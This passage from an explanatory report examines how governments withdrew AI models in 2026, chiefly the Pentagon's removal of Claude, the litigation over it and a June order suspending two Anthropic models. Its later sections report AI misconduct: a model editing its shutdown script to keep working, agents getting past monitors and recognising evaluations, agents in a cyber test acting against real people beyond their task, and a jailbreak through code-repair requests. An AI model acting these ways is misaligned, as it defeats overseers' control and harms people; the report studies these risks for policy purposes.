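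The military was using Claude in operations in Iran at the time. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

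Claude was still in use at the end of August. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, which relayed the BBC's story, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

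One of those systems was Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", so the remaining work was presumably in other systems.

Maven's developers had used Claude to build many of the system's prompts and workflows, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). A prompt is an instruction to a model, and one that works well with Claude may produce a worse answer from ChatGPT. To replace Claude, engineers therefore have to test each task again with the new model and may have to rewrite the prompt.

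The Pentagon also had to approve the replacements. Before it deploys a new version of Claude, the department and its cloud suppliers check the model's security and test it on prompts that resemble real tasks, comparing its answers with people's answers and with the results they expect from a model. Rival models presumably needed similar tests. Scientific American reports that technicians had to remove Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. An expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Users also had to learn the typical mistakes of the new models, because these differ from model to model.

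The government also had few alternatives ready. xAI had become the second company approved for classified settings only in the week of Trump's order. Michael later said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake.

Civilian agencies acted much faster than the Pentagon. On 27 February the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform it runs for other agencies. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The civilian agencies and the Pentagon had received the same presidential order, but blocking a chatbot on office computers is much easier than removing a model from software that other work depends on.

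### What replaced Claude

The Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which users can run on their own computers. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, described the change in a television interview on 11 October, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. He said it had no operational impact and that people building applications can now choose among models.

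Michael also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. These impressions come from the official in charge of the switch and a supplier that kept its business, so they are weak evidence that nothing was lost. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. But this official mainly blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the complaint is also weak evidence about the models.

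Other AI models took over Claude's work, so the removal was a substitution. A reversal, meaning a return to planning without AI, would have been much harder. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day had once taken 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it in four hours with AI. Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, AI cut the work from 4,000 hours to four. Even if he exaggerated a great deal, the Pentagon would have needed many more planners to go back to the old process.

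### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The results so far conflict:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A law on the military's national security systems | A law on federal purchasing in general |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and Trump's order | 8 April: left the designation in force |
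| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Position in mid-November | Designation cancelled | Designation in force, with Anthropic seeking a rehearing by the full court |

The government argued that it could not trust Anthropic. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that the military could not rely on a "black box" from a hostile company that might disable the model or change its behaviour. He said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The government later told the court that it was mainly concerned that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of the model.

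The appeals court accepted much of this reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, raised the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At a hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

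Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with Anthropic that the government was punishing the company for speaking publicly about AI safety. She noted that Michael had written his memo after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael also emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin found both the email and Hegseth's threat to declare Anthropic essential to national security hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

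Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it could not access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military had deployed it. This resolves the concern about interference during an operation, but does not fully resolve the concern that a company could train unwanted behaviour into its next model, since tests before deployment might miss it. That risk exists with every supplier, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than comparable models.

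Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court, defended the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but less clearly a reason to cut the company off from other customers, as Hegseth's post had tried to do. The government said in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

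On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law professor Simona Grossi said the government would have to explain how it could enforce the surviving designation without violating Lin's ruling.

Neither court could have made the military keep using Claude. Lin's order of 26 March expressly let the Pentagon change suppliers, and Anthropic accepted that the military could do so. The Pentagon could also have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the Yale Journal on Regulation points out. The litigation matters mostly because it bears on what else the government may do to a company whose terms it rejects. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026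 revenue.

### The June export-control order

The second withdrawal began at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, when Anthropic received a government order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had launched both models that week, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but only partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use Mythos 5.

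The order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day, saying this was necessary to ensure compliance. It probably had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at such short notice. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised other AI companies to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

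Anthropic could withdraw the models within hours because it controlled its customers' access to them, but it did not control the military's copies of Claude. Customers had no phase-out period, though they could still use Anthropic's older models. The company said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. The method apparently involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and someone who can find flaws in software can use them to attack it as well as repair it.

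There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly on such a warning. Anthropic conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that worked broadly. If officials believed foreign attackers could use the model, a delay might have allowed irreversible damage.

Anthropic replied that the evidence did not justify recalling a model. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that no leading company could release a new model under that standard. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

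This account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from downplaying it. But outsiders could test the company's claim about other models, and had no comparable way to examine the government's reasons. The order would have been easier to defend if officials had told Anthropic exactly what the concern was and what would resolve it.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible, but gave no date. The company released updated versions of both models in November, so the suspension did not end either product line.

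### Agencies that still wanted the models

Parts of the government wanted Anthropic's models throughout the dispute. In April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began using an earlier version of Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for wider use. The NSA is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a security risk. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June agencies were still asking for Mythos and the White House had given them no clear guidance.

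On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA could no longer use the newer Mythos 5 model. The headline links the loss to the Pentagon dispute, but Anthropic had disabled Mythos 5 for all customers only 11 days earlier, so the effects of the two government actions are hard to separate. An agency responsible for cybersecurity lost a tool it had chosen to use, even though no one had reported that it performed badly there.

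Demand from civilian agencies also continued. The Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day, Michael posted that the company was still a designated supply-chain risk. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement law expert, told FedScoop that the government's position was contradictory.

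## Which lessons carry over to more capable AI?

In 2026, Anthropic's models went out of use over seven months at the Pentagon and within hours in another case in June. Two cases are too few to show how withdrawing frontier models usually goes, so much of the argument rests on analogy with older, simpler systems. The easiest way to check the analogy is to consider separately each condition that helped earlier withdrawals: someone noticed the harm, a person could challenge a specific decision, an identifiable body could order a stop, staff had a fallback process, and stopping cost less than continuing.

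### Noticing the harm

Some faults should be easier to find in a general-purpose model than in a secret fraud score. Reporters tested New York's MyCity chatbot by typing questions into it, and millions of people use the leading commercial models every day. A fault they find may also affect a government office that uses the same model, although the office will give the model its own instructions and data.

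AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks of many steps, are harder to check. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers commonly have a second model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so that the second model can block harmful actions. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release. They found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

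AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

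These are test results, and in some of the tests the researchers had told the model to evade control. They don't show how often an agent in a benefits office would hide a mistake. Agencies can also find many faults without reading a model's reasoning. Reporters measured the bias in Sweden's fraud model without seeing the model, by comparing the people it selected with a random sample. The same method would work on a frontier model that handles thousands of similar claims. It would not work well on an agent that does a different job each time, because there would be no comparable cases.

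### Challenging a decision

Many earlier challenges to algorithmic systems began with something definite, such as a false debt or a cut in care hours. A general-purpose model may leave no such evidence. If a caseworker asks a model to summarise a long file and the summary omits a doctor's letter, the claimant sees only a refusal signed by a human and has no score to dispute. The caseworker may not know that anything was missing.

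An agency can store each prompt and answer, which would be better evidence than a caseworker's memory of how much a risk score influenced her. But an AI agent's record may be long and hard to interpret. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026), which followed 25 interviews with experts, treats investigating incidents as a separate part of oversight, alongside auditing models before release and monitoring them in use.

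Lawsuits may also be too slow. The Arkansas care case took 16 months to reach its main ruling, and the Idaho case took more than four years. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and an updated version in November. By the time a court ruled on a model, the agency would probably have moved to another version, and it could argue that the case no longer mattered. A challenge to how an agency uses AI, such as its failure to give reasons, would hold up better than a challenge to a particular model.

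A successful challenge could also be narrower. A court could stop an agency from using a model to set care hours but still let it use the same model for translation. For general-purpose AI, ending one use will often be more sensible than removing the model.

### Ordering a stop

A company that serves a model over the internet from its own servers can cut off all its customers at once, as Anthropic did in June. Without the vendor's cooperation, no government could have done that with PredPol, whose customers were dozens of separate police forces.

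Regulators have some power over these companies. European authorities can order the withdrawal of an AI system that breaks the AI Act. In China, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Part of the assessment is political, since models must uphold "core socialist values". The regulator at least learns from registration which models exist and whom to contact about them.

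A central switch has no effect on copies the company doesn't control, such as the military's copies of Claude. Open-weight models are a more extreme case, because anyone can download them and no one can recall every copy. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how developers could restrict or withdraw models after release, excludes open models because most of its measures would be unenforceable.

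Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones in at least one dangerous field. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If a government had a closed model withdrawn because it could help attackers, similar help might be freely available within half a year.

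But most withdrawals in this record aimed only to end a government's own use of a system. An agency can delete its copy of an open-weight model at any time. It can also keep running that copy if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms, which makes open-weight models a useful fallback. The disadvantage is that no outside company can switch the model off if the agency ignores a serious fault.

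An agency may take longer to find a model in its software than to order its removal. The military got Claude partly through Palantir's software, and a welfare office could similarly have one model in its document search, its call-centre software and a contractor's case-management system. Without a list of the products that contain the model, staff would find it hard to obey an order to stop using it.

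Laboratory experiments suggest that a model might also interfere with its own shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, altered the shutdown script to keep working, in some runs even after being told to allow the shutdown. Palisade had put the script where the models could edit it, and public accounts of the two withdrawals in 2026 describe nothing similar. The experiment is a good reason to keep an agent's shutdown controls outside the systems it can change, but weak evidence that a government would be unable to switch one off.

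### Falling back on another model

The clearest advantage of frontier models over older systems is that AI companies compete to supply them. Idaho spent years looking for another way to set care budgets, whereas the Pentagon could choose among several companies' models, although testing and installing them took months.

Switching to another company's model works only if that model doesn't have the same fault. It solved the Pentagon's problem because the dispute was about one company's terms. The June order concerned a way around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic said other public models could find the same software flaws. If that was right, customers who switched to a rival would have kept the risk. Switching would also fail if a court found that language models in general could not give adequate reasons for refusing a benefit, and the agency would then need people who could do the work.

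### Do people lose the skill?

Frimpong argues that staff may not recover their old abilities after a system is withdrawn, though organisations often expect them to. Frimpong draws on earlier research on automation but doesn't measure the effect in any agency. The best measurements of this effect come from medicine, where doctors have used AI to find growths in the bowel.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctors had started to use software that marks possible growths on the screen, but still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software, some from before it was introduced and some from after. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the share in which the doctor found at least one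 adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. With 795 colonoscopies in the first group and 648 in the second, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 points, assuming each colonoscopy was independent. It is harder to tell whether the software caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London said that the endoscopy department had undergone major changes during the study.

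A trial in Norway tested something closer to a withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres:

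| Phase | 6 experienced doctors | 7 inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After AI was removed | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, since those doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work.

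The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors had also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning. By the last phase they had been in the study for about two years on average, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

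Either study applies to government work only by analogy. The doctors still did every examination themselves, while software pointed things out on the screen. A caseworker who lets a model read the file and draft the decision gives up much more of the task, and might lose more skill. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens to someone trained entirely with AI.

Losing staff could matter more than losing skill. An agency that uses AI to do the same work with fewer people can't return to the old process by retraining those who remain. It would need the budget to hire more people, even if the remaining staff had kept all their skills. If Palantir's figures for planning strikes are even roughly right, one person with AI replaced dozens of planners.

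### The cost of stopping

O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as customers came to depend on them. Hardly anyone had had time to build anything that depended on Microsoft's chatbot Tay or Meta's model Galactica before the companies withdrew them. Microsoft removed Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up.

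The 2026 cases fit this pattern. Fable 5 had been available for only days when Anthropic disabled it, and customers could return to older models. Claude had been in military use since 2024, long enough for engineers to build other software around it. But the government gave the Pentagon months to comply and Anthropic's other customers no time, so the cases differed in more than dependence.

An official who receives a warning about a model has to compare two costs. Stopping immediately is worthwhile, in money terms, if

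p × H > c × d

where p is the chance that the warning is right, H is the harm that would follow if the model stayed in use, c is the cost of each day without it, and d is the number of days until a replacement is working. Suppose that the warning has a 5 percent chance of being right and the harm would be $2 billion. The expected harm is then $100 million. If each day without the model costs $1 million and replacing it takes 210 days, stopping costs $210 million and the official should probably keep the model running while looking for a safer option. If a tested replacement could be ready in 20 days, stopping costs only $20 million and is clearly better.

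The figures are invented, but they show why a capable model can be harder to withdraw in one respect and easier in another. Its usefulness raises c, while competition between suppliers can lower d. Officials should be sceptical of high estimates of c, since Robodebt's promised savings turned into a loss. The formula also leaves out who bears each cost, which mattered in Robodebt because benefit recipients suffered the errors while the government counted the savings.

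### What plans exist?

The best-known general guide is the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, set procedures for phasing systems out without creating new risks, and plan for failures in high-risk systems from other companies. Another provision, quoted in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, recommends deciding in advance who can "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that does not perform as intended.

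NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion playbook, suggests considering non-automated or partly automated methods. It also recommends asking users and affected groups what harm removing a system could cause. Few agencies in this record seem to have asked them.

These provisions address many of the weaknesses that delayed earlier withdrawals, but they are voluntary and describe outcomes in such general terms that an organisation could satisfy them with an untested written plan. NIST is now revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

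O'Brien and colleagues describe in more detail what companies that run frontier models could do. A developer could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper also recommends deciding beforehand what would trigger each measure and arranging fallbacks for customers in safety-critical work. In one invented scenario, a company discovers that people are misusing its model and limits use for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services.

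If Anthropic had checked its customers' identities before the June suspension, it might have kept the models online for most of them, though customers would have given up some privacy.

The paper also recommends that contracts allow developers to restrict a model after release. Governments may resist this. The Pentagon's stated fear was that a supplier might disable a model during an operation. For critical public services, it would be better to let the agency control its own copy and require the supplier to report serious faults immediately. The agency would then need someone with the authority to act on the report, and an outside body to check that the agency did so.

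Later proposals focus on warning governments sooner. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, even if it harmed no one, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

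A similar rule might have helped with older systems, although this is again an analogy. It would have required Australian officials to report the poor results of their 2014 test of income averaging to someone outside the department before Robodebt began.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of companies including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and finds commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready. These commitments are aimed at severe risks, so they would not stop a model that was unfair to benefit claimants. The company that profits from the model also usually decides whether its capabilities are dangerous enough to trigger the commitment.

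### Which arrangements have been tried?

AISI itself has paused tests and set conditions for resuming them. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and listed three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during the tests, and a reassessment of test design. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most testing.

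Sweden's Försäkringskassan set no such conditions when it gave up its fraud model. But AISI's case was easy, because no member of the public depended on the tests and AISI itself judged whether it had met its conditions.

An agency could also give a model an expiry date, authorising it for a year and ending its use unless a named official renewed it on the basis of new evidence. This would shift the burden of proof from critics, who usually carry it now, to the officials who want to keep the system. Ordinary contracts already work a little like this, and Houston's school board let its contract for teacher ratings lapse in 2016. Renewal could become routine, though. When US agencies faced an earlier deadline for AI safeguards, 206 uses received extensions.

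Expiry dates suit frontier models fairly well because developers replace the models so often. An agency that has to test a new version anyway could test a competitor's model and a manual process at the same time, and renew only if at least one of these alternatives works.

Software engineers already rehearse failures. Chaos Monkey, a Netflix program listed among the references in NIST's playbook, switches off servers at random to test whether the service keeps running. Replacing a server with an identical one is much simpler than replacing a model with a different model or with people, so success in such drills doesn't prove that an agency could cope without its AI. No government appears to have published the results of a planned rehearsal with a frontier model.

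The Norwegian trial offers a better design because the researchers measured doctors' performance before they had the software, while they used it and after they lost it. An agency could do something similar by sending a random 5 percent of its cases to staff who work without the model, then comparing their speed and errors with those of staff who use it. This would keep some staff in practice and show how a sudden withdrawal would affect speed and errors. The agency would give up about 5 percent of the time the model saves.
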